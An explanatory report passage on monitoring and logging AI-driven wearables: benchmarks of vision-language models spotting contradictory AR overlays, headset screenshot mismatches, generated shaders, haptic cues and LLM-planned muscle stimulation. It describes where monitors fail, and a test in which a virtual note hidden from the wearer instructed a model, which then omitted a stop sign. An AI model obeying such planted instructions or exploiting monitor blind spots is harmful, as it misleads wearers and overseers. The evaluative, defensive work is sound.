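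### Finding contradictions without the real view

A monitor may not have access to the real scene. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests what models can do with the augmented view alone. Its test set, ContrAR, contains 312 Quest 3 videos from five kinds of application, including navigation, safety inspection and shopping. In half of the videos, two virtual items contradict each other. For example, a label says a car door is locked while an icon shows it unlocked.

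The researchers tested each of 11 models with one frame from the video and with three. The table shows each model's better result and the delay for that setting. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Frames | Correct | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 88.14% | 19.29 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 86.54% | 16.61 s |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 84.62% | 7.26 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 83.97% | 14.29 s |
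| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 79.81% | 9.90 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 68.59% | 18.01 s |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 68.27% | 27.76 s |
| Grok 2 Vision | 3 | 66.03% | 6.28 s |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 3 | 64.10% | 14.93 s |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 3 | 58.97% | 4.29 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 58.01% | 8.46 s |
| GPT-4o with recognised text only | 1 | 56.41% | 4.58 s |

GPT-5 did best, but its lead over GPT-4o was only about 11 videos, and GPT-4o took just over a third of the time. Extra frames raised GPT-4o's score from 79.17% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 71.47%. All these models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

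GPT-5's mistakes included failing to recognise a weather icon as virtual. In another video, an arrow led to a lift that was out of order, and GPT-5 misread the arrow as indicating a different route. It also raised a false alarm about an advertisement for a discount and a notice that the discount had expired, although the two were consistent.

A more basic weakness is that a monitor of this kind looks for disagreement between virtual items, so it would miss a false arrow displayed on its own. The monitor also doesn't identify which application drew each item, so investigators couldn't trace even a correct alarm to the application responsible. The platform could solve this second problem by logging the source of each item it draws.

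### How far people travel before the warning

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 10 metres in 7 seconds, enough to cross a two-lane road. A car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in the same time. The table shows the same calculation for the average delays.

| Check | Delay | Walking | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViDDAR, hidden object already named | 0.53 s | 0.7 m | 7 m | 15 m |
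| VIM-Sense | 7.07 s | 10 m | 98 m | 196 m |
| ViDDAR, changed meaning | 9.62 s | 13 m | 134 m | 267 m |
| GPT-5 on ContrAR | 19.29 s | 27 m | 268 m | 536 m |

A driver travelling at 100 km/h who sees a false exit number 150 metres before the turn would reach it in 5.4 seconds, before VIM-Sense had finished checking the overlay. Xiu and Gorlatova consider the delay acceptable for uses such as indoor navigation and assembly training, but possibly too long for driving. Even in those slower uses, detecting misleading overlays may be harder than the trials suggest, because the people testing VIM-Sense on a phone pressed a button to start each check, and someone who has no reason to suspect an overlay won't press it.

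The delay comes largely from the step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a verdict without the intermediate questions, it answered in 3.35 seconds, but its accuracy fell to 62.83%. Faster models should ease this trade-off. A device could also delay each overlay until the check is complete. That would work for a museum label, but a navigation arrow that arrives seven seconds late may point down the wrong street.

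### Would a written description be enough?

These experiments directly test the objection that software can describe any output in text. On ContrAR, GPT-4o received only the words that text-recognition software had found in the frame. The words were a poor substitute for the picture, as GPT-4o was right about 176 of the 312 videos, and guessing would have got about 156.

This version of the objection is weak, though, because a better description would mention arrows, icons and positions as well as words. The successful monitors write such descriptions. In VIM-Sense, GPT-4o describes the scene and the virtual content in words before it gives a verdict. Recognised text also helps when the model has the pictures. Without that text, VIM-Sense would have judged 393 pairs correctly instead of 402.

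The altered exit sign poses a harder problem. A perfectly accurate description of the wearer's view would read "a green motorway sign for exit 8", and a monitor that read it would find nothing wrong. Detecting the error requires comparing the altered sign with the real one, which gives exit 3. More detail about the augmented view wouldn't help unless the log also contained the real view.

Software could describe both views in text so that someone could compare the descriptions. This would catch the exit number if both descriptions mentioned it. Logging the two pictures instead means nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter, but it raises the same privacy problems as logging pictures from camera glasses.

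### What a screenshot can prove

Keeping pictures is useful as evidence only if they match what the wearer saw. Xiu (2026), in *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes*, shows that a headset's screenshots may not. Let S be everything in the screenshot and H everything visible to the wearer. Developers often assume that S and H are the same, but two other regions can exist:

- S \ H, which the software captures but the wearer cannot see
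- H \ S, which the wearer sees but the software does not capture

To compare a Quest 3 screenshot with what the wearer sees, Xiu wore the headset while sitting 0.95 metres from a whiteboard with a grid on it. Looking steadily at the centre, Xiu noted the outermost grid points that were still visible, then marked them on the screenshot. The headset had exported the screenshot as a rectangle from the left eye's view, but the area Xiu could see with both eyes was roughly an ellipse. The screenshot therefore included corners that Xiu could not see, and the hidden strip was wider on the left than on the right.

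Xiu then gave four screenshots to GPT-5.4, each with a question that a wearer or an application might ask:

| Scene | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Road | The wearer could not see a virtual note with instructions for the model | The model did not mention a stop sign that it had named when the note was absent |
| Living room | The wearer could not see a mock credit card | The model read out the card number |
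| Kitchen | The wearer could not see a stop sign | The model named the sign as the main safety concern, not the knife in front of the wearer |
| Advertising screen | The wearer could see contact details that the screenshot left out | The model could not supply them |

This was a pilot with one observer and one headset. Xiu did not repeat the measurement, and the boundary will shift with the fit of the headset and the distance between the wearer's eyes. The four scenes show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often.

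Even so, the finding weakens screenshots as evidence of what a wearer did or didn't see. Suppose a headset displays the warning "Do not use while crossing roads" in the lower left corner. After an accident, the company produces a screenshot showing the warning, although the wearer never had it in view. This resembles the voice transcripts that included sentences nobody had heard. In the reverse case, a wearer complains about a false instruction near the bottom of the view, but the screenshot doesn't include it, so the wearer seems to have made it up.

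The problem may also affect research. Xiu and colleagues recorded the ContrAR videos with the Quest 3's built-in recorder to match the user's actual view. The problem would not affect contradictions near the centre, but a model could get credit for spotting one nearer the edge that a wearer would have missed.

Xiu suggests cropping screenshots to the area the wearer can probably see, even if this loses some of what they did see. Cropping is a sensible protection against hidden instructions and accidental leaks of private information. For accident records, keeping the whole frame and marking the estimated boundary on it, along with the headset's model and lens settings, would make more sense. An investigator could then treat anything outside the line as probably unseen. The wearer may still have missed something inside the line, as the cards in the Washington study were meant to show.

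An outsider can check the delivered output without the company's help. Xiu placed a small USB camera behind the headset's lens, roughly where an eye would be, to illustrate the mismatch. A tester could do the same in a room with known signs and record the real room with a second camera. Comparing the recordings would show whether overlays were late, misplaced or covering something important. The recordings would not capture how people respond, so testers could also adapt the fixed-wording test by keeping the room the same, varying only the overlay, and recording which door people choose.

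### When a model rewrites the view

The overlays discussed so far have been separate items such as arrows and labels, but *ShadAR* (Mei, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that changes how the whole scene looks. A person wearing a Quest 3 headset says something like "Blur everything except my screen". Speech recognition software transcribes the request and sends it with a picture of the current view to GPT-5.2, which writes a shader, a small program that sets the colour of each pixel. A desktop computer prepares the shader for the headset, which applies it to the live video. Separate software tracks where people and objects are.

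In a test of 30 requests, the change took an average of 33 seconds to appear when the model did little reasoning and 43 seconds when it did more. The first attempt at the code had no syntax errors for 26 requests with little reasoning and 28 with more.

In ShadAR, the request and the program are both text, which helps oversight because a log could hold an exact copy of each. A reviewer could see from the code that the program detects people and blurs them.

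The program is a rule for changing pictures, so what the wearer sees depends on both the program and the scene, but the log contains only the program. A program that blurs people may help someone concentrate in a busy office. If the wearer forgets to turn it off and walks to a car park, the same code blurs a child behind a reversing car, though the logged text is unchanged.

The code also depends on software that can make mistakes. ShadAR recognises types of object but not individuals, so a request to highlight one person in red will also highlight the next person who walks in. An object's outline lags slightly behind the video because detection takes 23 to 31 milliseconds.

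Reading the code could still prevent some harm. The object detector has a fixed list of 80 types, including people, cars, traffic lights and stop signs. A platform could reject any program that hides one of these by name, and the half-minute wait leaves time to check. But this check would miss a request like "Blur everything except my screen", which names only the screen and hides everything else. A stronger test would run each new program on staged street scenes and measure what disappears, much as ViDDAR measures overlap.

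To find out what people might want from such a system, Mei and colleagues held a 90-minute workshop with 21 researchers who study how people use computers. Working in five groups, the participants came up with 63 prompts and used 26 of them to create effects. Some of the effects were clearly beneficial. One participant with red-green colour blindness asked for help telling the two colours apart, and then noticed for the first time that someone else was wearing a green hoodie.

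Many prompts described a goal and left the method to the model. "Make me laugh", for example, produced googly eyes and distorted faces. When two groups asked to feel as if they were on an LSD trip, one got neon halos and the other got kaleidoscopic double vision. A log of the prompt alone would therefore be a poor record of what the wearer saw.

Of the 63 prompts, 17 (27%) were aimed at people. One participant wanted to blur people they didn't like. Mei and colleagues point out that the crowded room may have encouraged such ideas, and 21 specialists are not typical users. But these prompts raise a problem that arrows and labels mostly do not, because the person whose appearance changes is usually not the user and has no way of knowing about the change.

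One group asked the system to give the people around them a nude colour, as a joke that might ease social anxiety. OpenAI's model refused to write the code. The refusal followed from OpenAI's content policy, not from a legal process or a decision by the wearer or the people in view. Many people would agree with it, but another provider could decide differently, and an open model run on the wearer's own computer might not refuse.

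Mei and colleagues argue that future systems should give wearers and bystanders control over which changes are allowed, by whom and in which settings. They also think people should have the final say over changes to their own appearance. This would be hard to apply in a crowded street, where a headset would have to recognise each passer-by, or receive a signal from them, to determine what they had agreed to. A simpler rule could forbid changes to strangers by default, with exceptions for effects such as colour correction that apply equally to the whole scene.

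## Vibration cues from wristbands and navigation aids

A haptic cue, which is a signal given through touch, can tell a blind person which way to walk, and several research groups have tried using one to make people less anxious. For either purpose, the simplest log is a line such as "cue sent, 14:02:07". A vibration leaves no image for an investigator to review, unlike a headset display, whose screenshots can mislead but at least resemble what the wearer saw.

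### What "cue sent" leaves out

*Haptic Biofeedback for Wakeful Rest* (Lee, Filpe and colleagues, 2025) describes a device for relaxing people lying on a sofa with their eyes closed. The table shows the parts of its cue.

| Part of the cue | In this device |
|---|---|
| Place | Wrist, back of the hand, forearm or shoulder |
| Strength | Two small motors built for 5 volts and run at 3.3 |
| Frequency | About 150 vibrations per second |
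| Rhythm | Pulses of a quarter of a second, about 1.4 seconds apart |
| Timing | The gap changes with the wearer's heart rate, which a chest strap updates about once a second |

Let h be the wearer's heart rate in beats per minute, which the software limits to between 40 and 65. The number of seconds from one pulse to the next is

τ = 60 / (0.7h),

so the pulses are 30% slower than h. At 60 beats per minute, τ is 1.43 seconds. Because of the limit, someone with a heart rate of 70 and someone with a heart rate of 110 both get a pulse every 1.32 seconds. The participants averaged 71.4, so the rhythm probably didn't adapt at all for much of the experiment. If the heart rate signal drops out, the software assumes a rate of 60. A log that holds only the interval therefore can't distinguish a calm wearer from a disconnected strap.

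The strength of a vibration is harder to determine. This type of motor spins an off-centre weight, and its force is F = mr(2πf)², where m is the mass of the weight, r is its distance from the axle and f is the number of turns per second. A motor that runs 20% slow produces 36% less force for the same command. A weak battery or a worn motor could have that effect.

The vibration also has to reach the skin and get noticed. A loose strap or a thick sleeve weakens it, walking can mask it, and skin becomes less sensitive with age, cold and nerve damage. Experimenters control much of this in the laboratory. In *Soothing Sensations*, Borgstedt, Macdonald and colleagues (2024) packed their motor in modelling clay to spread the vibration. Lee and colleagues' 20 participants found the pulses easiest to recognise on the wrist, but more comfortable on the forearm and shoulder. *A first look at individuals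 affective ratings of vibrations* suggests that people may differ substantially in how they rate the same vibration.

A device could use an accelerometer, the motion sensor in most wristbands, to check that its motor moved. The sensor must take more than 300 readings per second to capture 150 vibrations per second. At 50 readings per second, every reading can fall at the same point in the motor's turn, so a strong buzz may look like no movement. Even a good recording of the casing's movement doesn't show what the wearer felt.

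Reviewers who aren't wearing the device need some substitute for the sensation. *HapTurk* (2016) tried two substitutes for 10 high-quality vibrations, pictures of their characteristics and cruder vibrations on the reviewers' own phones. A phone could presumably reproduce a wristband's rhythm well enough for an audit, but not how strong the vibration feels to the wearer.

### Wristbands that imitate a slow heartbeat

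People often notice their hearts racing when they are anxious, so a slow beat on the wrist might calm them. Costa and colleagues tested this with EmotionCheck (2016) on 67 university students who had to give a presentation. The systematic review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* reports that only one of the four groups felt a vibration based on their real heartbeat. The students who felt a steady 60 beats per minute, and believed it was their own heart rate, stayed less anxious than the others.

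In BoostMeUp (2019), Costa's group had 72 people take maths tests under pressure while wearing a vibrating smartwatch. Slow pulses reduced anxiety and improved scores, and fast pulses did the opposite. Every group felt vibrations, so the experiment is better evidence that pulse speed matters than that wearing the watch helps.

Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, tested a commercial wristband called doppel. They had 52 people prepare a speech on animal research for a small audience and told them the band measured blood pressure. The experimenter warned everyone that they might feel some vibration. For 25 people, the band then gave a double beat about 20% slower than their resting heart rate, capped at 65 beats per minute. For the other 27, the band stopped after ten seconds.

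Anxiety scores, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from 30.2 to 38.1 with the pulses and from 33.1 to 47.0 without them. The difference between these increases was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Skin conductance also rose less with the pulses. Average heart rate did not differ between the groups, so a monitor that relied on heart rate would have missed the effect.

Nobody asked the participants to follow the pulse, and none of them suspected its purpose. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that the effect doesn't depend on direct attention, but they did not measure how much attention people paid. They compared a slow pulse only with no pulse, so a faster pulse, or any steady buzz, might have worked as well. The experimenter knew which participants were getting the pulse, and the research team included people from the company that made the band.

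Later experiments give the idea weaker support. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) showed film clips to 30 people and analysed data from 26. Each person felt their own heartbeat through a Fitbit watch during one block of clips, a recording of a stranger's heartbeat during another, and nothing during a third. At the start, the facilitator told them that the vibration matched their own heartbeat.

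The type of feedback had no significant overall effect on how much the clips disturbed people. In one exploratory comparison, true feedback seemed to help people who habitually calm themselves by attending to their bodies. That result was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although the researchers write in places as if it were. With 26 people, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The watch's heart rate readings may also have been off by 4 to 9 beats per minute, so even the "true" heartbeat was approximate.

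Ten participants described the vibration as grounding or supportive, eight found it unobtrusive, and three found it mildly uncomfortable or distracting. One of those three felt more in control without it. Kim and colleagues also found no improvement in how accurately people counted their own heartbeats. An earlier randomised trial by Dobrushina, Tamim and colleagues, *Interoceptive training with real-time haptic versus visual heartbeat feedback*, found that feeling one's true heartbeat did improve heartbeat perception.

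Lee and colleagues found lower heart rates with pulses on the wrist, forearm or shoulder than with no vibration, but no change in brain activity associated with relaxation. They too did not test any other rhythm.

Borgstedt and colleagues added a heartbeat to PARO, a robot seal. They interviewed 30 people who had watched horror clips alone, with the ordinary robot and with the modified one. Several felt calmer with the heartbeat. One said of the modified robot, "I could feel it responding to my moods". PARO does react to touch, but the researchers had fixed the heartbeat in advance at 80% of each person's resting heart rate. An investigator relying on this account would look for a mood sensor that the robot didn't have.

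A gentle pulse probably reduces anxiety for some people during a short laboratory task. The evidence that the pulse must be slow comes mainly from Costa's group, and there is even less evidence that it must resemble a heartbeat. None of these experiments shows what happens after months of daily use.

In *The influence of false interoceptive feedback on emotional state*, 60 young adults stood at the edge of a raised surface. Those who received false feedback of a fast heart rate felt more afraid and less stable than those who received slow feedback or none. If vibration works the same way, a fault that speeds up a calming wristband could harm the wearer, particularly on a ladder.

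People no longer need special hardware to try heartbeat-like pulses. In *App*, a post on a forum run by the watchmaker Garmin, a developer describes writing a program that produces them on an ordinary watch. The developer admits that the science "isn't exactly conclusive" and that an earlier commercial wristband disappeared from the market.

### How the .lumen headset chooses a direction

The .lumen glasses guide blind people with vibrations on the forehead. EFTM's *lumen glasses for the blind showcased at CES 2026* (2026) compares the sensation to the tug of a guide dog's leash. Guide dogs are scarce, with about 28,000 for 40 million people with visual disabilities, according to 3DEXPERIENCE Lab's *Lumen building glasses that empower the blind to live a better life*. The headset adapts technology from self-driving vehicles and works roughly as follows:

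1. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, capture the surroundings. Lidar News' *Lidar Glasses for the Visual Impaired* reports that the software scans them 100 times per second.
2. The software looks for walkable ground, obstacles at foot and head height, and landmarks such as stairs and crossings.
3. It chooses a safe direction.
4. Vibrations steer the wearer that way. A pulse at the centre of the forehead marks the safe path, according to inVISION's *Follow the Vibrations*.

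New European Bauhaus' *lumen* describes a separate function that warns the wearer to make an emergency stop. The wearer has to tell "this way" from "stop" by feel, so a log that recorded both simply as cues would be nearly useless after a fall.

The direction also depends on where the wearer's head is pointing. If someone turns their head at 100 degrees per second and the pulse arrives 0.2 seconds after the scan, the pulse is off by 20 degrees. This delay can occur even at 100 scans per second, because the software still has to choose a path and the motor has to start. A belt is unaffected by most head movement, but with eight evenly spaced motors it can be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees, which would put someone about 2 metres off course after 5 metres. Frequent updates would normally correct the error sooner, but the correction might come too late for someone already beside a platform edge.

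More than 400 blind people in over 40 countries have tried the .lumen guidance feature. Their experience is useful to the designers, but the number of users doesn't show how often they collide with things. Better evidence exists for another wearable device that uses computer vision. Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable devices can reduce collision risk in blind and visually impaired people* (2021) reports that, in a randomised trial, the device cut collisions by 37% among people who already used a cane, a guide dog or both. That is a worthwhile benefit, but most collisions would still have happened, and the result may not apply to a headset with different sensors and cues.

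An investigator reconstructing a fall would need the distance measurements, the direction the software chose, the command to each motor and a common clock. The directions and commands take up only about 7 megabytes an hour at 20 bytes per entry and 100 entries per second. Distance measurements take up far more, but a headset could keep only the last minute of them, like the rolling buffer suggested for camera glasses. They would also expose bystanders less than photographs do, since they can show a kerb or a person's outline without a recognisable face. Anyone buying or auditing the headset should ask .lumen which of these records it keeps, for how long, and whether the wearer can obtain them.

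### Testing a cue that has a right answer

A navigation cue is correct or incorrect whatever the wearer thinks of it. If a post stands straight ahead and the headset signals "forward", the headset is wrong, just as a steering wheel is wrong if it buzzes when the car is in the middle of its lane. A tester can therefore find each fault separately:

1. **Without a wearer.** Mount the headset on a dummy head and move it past obstacles at measured positions. Record the vibration at the forehead and compare it with the correct direction. Include glass doors, overhanging branches, steps down and people walking across the path.
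2. **With the scene removed.** Send known cues to blind volunteers, first while they sit and then while they walk, and ask which way each one points. Repeat this with a hat, a loose strap and traffic noise.
3. **On a course.** Have volunteers walk past soft obstacles with their usual cane or dog. On half the runs, chosen at random, the software works normally but the motors stay off.
4. **On real streets.** Send a mobility instructor with each volunteer and film both the route and the wearer.

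The first stage detects errors in sensing and planning, and the second reveals cues that people misread. The silent runs in the third stage show what the headset adds to a cane, and whether people become careless when they expect a warning. Testers can try the most dangerous situations in virtual reality first. NYU Tandon's *New virtual reality-tested system shows promise in aiding navigation* describes such a test, in which a belt and sounds guided people among virtual obstacles.

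The course has to be difficult enough to produce collisions. For an 80% chance of detecting a 37% reduction, testers need roughly 95 collisions in the silent runs and 60 in the others. If people with canes hit one obstacle in 20, that takes 1,900 encounters in each mode. Twenty-four volunteers could manage this with two runs per mode past 40 obstacles. Testers would need somewhat more encounters if a few volunteers accounted for most of the collisions.

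### Testing a cue that has none

A tester can check that a calming band beats at the promised speed, but only people's responses can show whether 58 beats per minute was the right cue for someone about to give a speech. Testing those responses resembles the fixed-wording test for voices. The tester varies the rhythm and keeps the place, strength and total amount of vibration constant.

A study with four groups would answer most of the open questions. One group would feel a slow heartbeat, one a beat at their own resting rate, and one irregular pulses that don't resemble a heartbeat, while the fourth would wear a silent band. The third group matters because any buzz might distract people from their worries. *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* uses a similar control with sound, comparing false heartbeats with sounds that don't resemble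 a heartbeat. Everyone should hear the same explanation, and the person running the session shouldn't know which band is which.

The testers should name one main outcome beforehand, such as the anxiety score, and also measure performance, since a wearer could feel calmer but perform worse. Afterwards, they should ask wearers whether they noticed the pulses, what they thought the pulses meant, and whether they wanted to turn them off.

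To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 15.7/d² people in each group. Azevedo and colleagues' groups were large enough to give that chance only for differences of about 0.78 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would require about 175 people per group, or 700 in total.

A second experiment should tell participants what the band is for. Azevedo and colleagues' participants thought they were wearing a blood pressure monitor, whereas doppel's customers chose the speed of the beat in an app. Knowing the purpose could strengthen the effect through expectation, or weaken it if people start checking whether they feel calm.

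Borgstedt and colleagues sensibly excluded people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or a phobia, because horror films might have upset them. But people with anxiety disorders are among the most likely buyers of a calming wristband, and some of them find the sensation of a heartbeat frightening. A maker should test the band with them under clinical supervision, starting with short sessions and providing a button that stops the vibration immediately.

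## AI that moves the wearer's muscles

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) passes current between electrodes on the skin, and the muscle underneath contracts whether or not the wearer meant to move. Someone who feels a buzz on the wrist, by contrast, still decides whether to turn. The technique comes from rehabilitation medicine, and researchers have since used it to teach piano playing and sign language. Until recently, programmers had to write each movement in advance. Affordance++, a system from 2015, had six fixed sequences, one of which made people shake a spray can before painting. Because the sequence was fixed, it would also have made them shake a can of cooking oil.

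*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Chicago system in which a language model generates the movements when the wearer asks for help.

### From a request to a contraction

The wearer has camera glasses and a posture-tracking suit with 80 stimulation channels. In one demonstration, the wearer is in Germany, facing a tilt-turn window. The handle must point up before the top of the window can tilt inwards.

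1. The wearer says, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation." Software transcribes the request and adds a picture from the glasses and the wearer's location.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 uses all of this to write a short tutorial for opening the window.
3. In a second call, GPT-4.1 turns the tutorial into movements of particular limbs. It receives the wearer's posture as text, in phrases such as "palm up".
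4. A third call matches each movement to a list of movements that the electrodes can produce.
5. Rule-based software, with no language model, checks each movement against human joint limits and the wearer's posture.
6. A voice summarises the plan ("I will move fingers and arm") and waits for the wearer to say, "EMS, continue."
7. The electrodes make the fingers grip the handle, the forearm and shoulder turn it, and the elbow bend to pull.

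The fifth step matters because GPT-4.1 generated an instruction to turn the wrist by 180 degrees, which no wrist can do. The software spreads such a movement over the next joints up the arm. For example, if the instruction is for 45 degrees and the wrist can turn only 14 more, the elbow has to turn the other 31. If the whole arm can't turn far enough, the software cancels the instruction.

The limits come from published tables, so they may be too loose for someone with a stiff shoulder. Wearers can mention a weakness, but the system stores that information in the model's prompt, and the model's output might not account for it.

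During stimulation, the suit checks that the joint is moving as intended. If it hasn't moved after three seconds, the current stops. The wearer can also say "EMS, stop" or "pause", or push against the movement, which ends the session. After each movement, the glasses take another picture, and the model decides whether to continue, skip a step or repeat one, up to five times.

### How well the instructions matched the experts'

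Ho and colleagues first tested the written instructions on 12 tasks, including unclipping a cycling shoe, using a mitre saw and opening a pill bottle. Three of the researchers wrote a reference answer for each task and tried it out with electrodes on their own bodies. The score is the total of penalty points for the changes needed to turn the system's instructions into the reference answer. A missing movement adds 6 points and an extra one adds 1. Using the wrong side of the body, using the wrong joint and exceeding a joint limit each add 2.

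| Version of the system | Average cost | Average without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without posture | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without the picture, location or specific request | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without bodily constraints | 30.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 with only a list of valid movements | 45.6 | 19 |

The complete system scored best on every task, but it never matched a reference answer exactly. Its average of 10 changes is large because the reference answers averaged fewer than eight movements. Some differences may be harmless, since people can often do the same job with different movements.

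Removing the constraints had the greatest effect on the four tasks that tested bodily limits, where the average weighted penalty score rose from 20.3 to 41.3. Only the two versions without joint limits output impossible joint angles. The unweighted average on these tasks rose much less, from 13 to 16, so the apparent doubling depends heavily on the weights the researchers chose.

The complete system took 23.6 seconds on average to produce its instructions. GPT-4.1 alone took 7.2 seconds.

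### What people did with wrong instructions

Twelve people, with an average age of 25, then tried six tasks while wearing 26 electrodes that an experimenter had calibrated to be painless. They received correct instructions for the window. For the other five tasks, the researchers planted an error in the first set of instructions:

- The system treated a child-proof pill bottle as an ordinary one.
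- It pulled the release lever on a magnetic sweeper before the sweeper had picked up any nails.
- It added pointless elbow movements to the use of a disposable camera.
- It turned the neck instead of the hand holding an avocado tool.
- It shook the left hand when the spray can was in the right.

Participants could ask the system to repeat a step, slow down or "think again", which brought up the correct instructions. They succeeded in 66 of 72 trials (92%). Everyone opened the window, and 54 of the 60 trials with planted errors succeeded. The published percentages imply that participants asked for new instructions in 39 of those 54 and worked around the error in the other 15. In one of the six failed trials, the participant never opened the pill bottle. In the other five, participants painted successfully but didn't report understanding that they had to shake the can.

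These results are encouraging about people's ability to notice mistakes. They don't show how often the system makes mistakes, because the researchers chose the errors, or how much the electrodes helped, because nobody attempted the tasks without stimulation.

The study also left out several parts of the system. A hidden experimenter listened for commands and triggered stored movements, so participants never dealt with faulty speech recognition or a 24-second wait. The researchers turned off the spoken summary to see how people reacted to the stimulation alone. Participants often recognised an error only after feeling it. This was acceptable with a paint can, but the six tasks did not include the mitre saw or the vegetable knife from the written test.

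### Human Operator

A team at MIT built a simpler device, Human Operator, in a 48-hour hackathon in 2026. A head-mounted camera and a spoken request guide the stimulation, and the team demonstrated a wave, a few piano notes and an "OK" sign, according to Min's *What if AI could move your hand?* (2026). MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* identifies the AI model as Anthropic's Claude. Claude chooses the finger and wrist movements, and a small circuit board then operates relays that switch the current to the index, middle and little fingers, according to the project's code page, *Human Operator*, by danielkaijzer.

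The team has published demonstrations and code but no evaluation. It has not reported how many people tried the device, how often their hands made the intended movement, or how quickly they could stop it. That is normal for a weekend prototype, though the team promises "Mastery without the years" on the Human Operator website, *We gave AI a body*. The demonstrations show that a general-purpose model and fairly ordinary parts are enough to move someone's fingers, but not that the person learns anything.

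### A text stage just before the body

The Chicago system writes its plan in text at several stages before any current flows, so a monitor can read the output before it reaches the person, as with a chained voice assistant. Checks that take seven seconds are too slow for an overlay on a motorway, but here they would add less than a third to a 24-second wait.

A monitor that reads only the text would probably catch some of the planted errors. It could reject a neck movement in a plan for removing an avocado stone, and might detect that the sweeper was releasing nails it hadn't collected. It would need the picture to catch the wrong hand or the misidentified bottle. It would also have to keep checking during the task, because the model can repeat or skip steps after each new photo, and a safe list of movements can become unsafe in a different order.

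Outsiders can test this stage without attaching electrodes to anyone. Ho and colleagues published their code, the reference answers and the generated instructions, so an auditor could repeat the 12 tasks with a newer model or add more dangerous tasks.

The text stage is a design choice, however. Ho and colleagues point out on the project's website that a single model could go straight from the inputs to the stimulation. Their conference slides describe the reasoning of such assistants as "non-verbal", although the system they built reasons largely in text. A single model might respond faster, but a monitor would have to interpret currents and pulse lengths instead of text. Regulators or buyers who want a readable stage would have to ask for one.

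### Why the text doesn't determine the movement

An instruction such as "right elbow, flexion, 30 degrees" opens a window if the wearer's hand is on the handle, but spills coffee if the hand is holding a full cup. In the notation used earlier, T(x₁) = T(x₂) but the effects differ.

The strength of the contraction depends on calibration. In an experiment on reaction times, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, adjusted the current for each person between 1 and 10 milliamps and the length of the pulse between 30 and 500 microseconds. For a rectangular pulse, the electrical charge is

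q = I × w,

where I is the current and w is the length of the pulse. The charge could therefore range from 0.03 to 5 microcoulombs, a factor of about 167, while the written instruction remained "bend the ring finger".

Electrode placement matters just as much. Kasahara and colleagues excluded 3 of their first 15 recruits because the electrodes did not produce a precise tap. As a comparison, they put a second pair of electrodes about a centimetre from the first and calibrated it to cause tingling without bending the finger. A strap that slips by a centimetre could plausibly have a similar effect.

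Posture can also change between the request and the contraction, since the wearer has 24 seconds to shift their grip or step closer to the window. To reconstruct a movement, an investigator would need the following records on one clock:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The request, picture, location and posture given to the model | Whether the model had the right information |
| The text at each stage, including changes by the constraint software | Where a wrong instruction began |
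| A map and photograph of the electrodes | Which muscle each channel reached |
| Calibration settings and the chosen intensity | How strong the contraction should have been |
| Current measured at the electrodes | Whether the stimulation reached the skin |
| Joint angles and pictures before, during and after | How the body moved, and what it was holding |
| The wearer's own muscle signals | Whether the wearer had begun to move |
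| Spoken commands, resistance and the time the current stopped | Whether the wearer could interrupt |

The measured current is easy to overlook. SourcePulse's *Human-Operator by danielkaijzer*, a summary of a later version of the MIT code, describes a timestamped sequence of commands, which would be a useful log. But it says the software can use simulated hardware when there are connection problems, so the log could look complete even though the hand had received no current.

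Storage would be a minor problem. If a system recorded 60 joint angles and three settings for each of 80 channels, 100 times per second at four bytes per value, a ten-second movement would take up 1.2 megabytes. Pictures from the system's camera glasses would take up more, and they raise the same privacy problems as pictures from other camera glasses.

### Movements that people claim as their own

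Kasahara and colleagues found that people can sincerely give the wrong answer when asked whether they or the machine performed an action, so asking the wearer may not reliably fill gaps in the log.

Twelve participants had to tap a target on a screen as soon as it appeared. In each of 50 trials per person, a pulse bent the ring finger at a random time between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling. Participants rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

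When the pulse came at about the same moment as the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the average rating was 6.81, but participants tapped no faster than usual. At timings between these two, the machine could make people tap faster without their noticing. Taps up to 80 milliseconds faster than a person's normal reaction received an average rating of 5.13, while taps 160 milliseconds faster averaged 1.89.

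The researchers fitted a curve to these ratings. Let g be the time gained in milliseconds and A the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017(g − 77.6))).

The curve gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for a gain of 160. It fits only moderately well (R² = 0.56), and people differed in how much help they could receive before they noticed. For a typical reaction time of 280 milliseconds and a 40-millisecond delay between pulse and tap, the pulse must come 160 milliseconds after the target appears to produce a gain of 80 milliseconds.

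A second experiment tested this timing on 12 new people. They tapped faster than with tingling alone, and felt more responsible for the tap than when the pulse came as soon as the target appeared. They felt less responsible than when they moved unaided with only tingling. On average, they rated their responsibility 6.4 in that case and 1.1 when they relaxed and let the machine tap for them. They probably gained less than 80 milliseconds, because they were already fast, with an average reaction time of 229 milliseconds.

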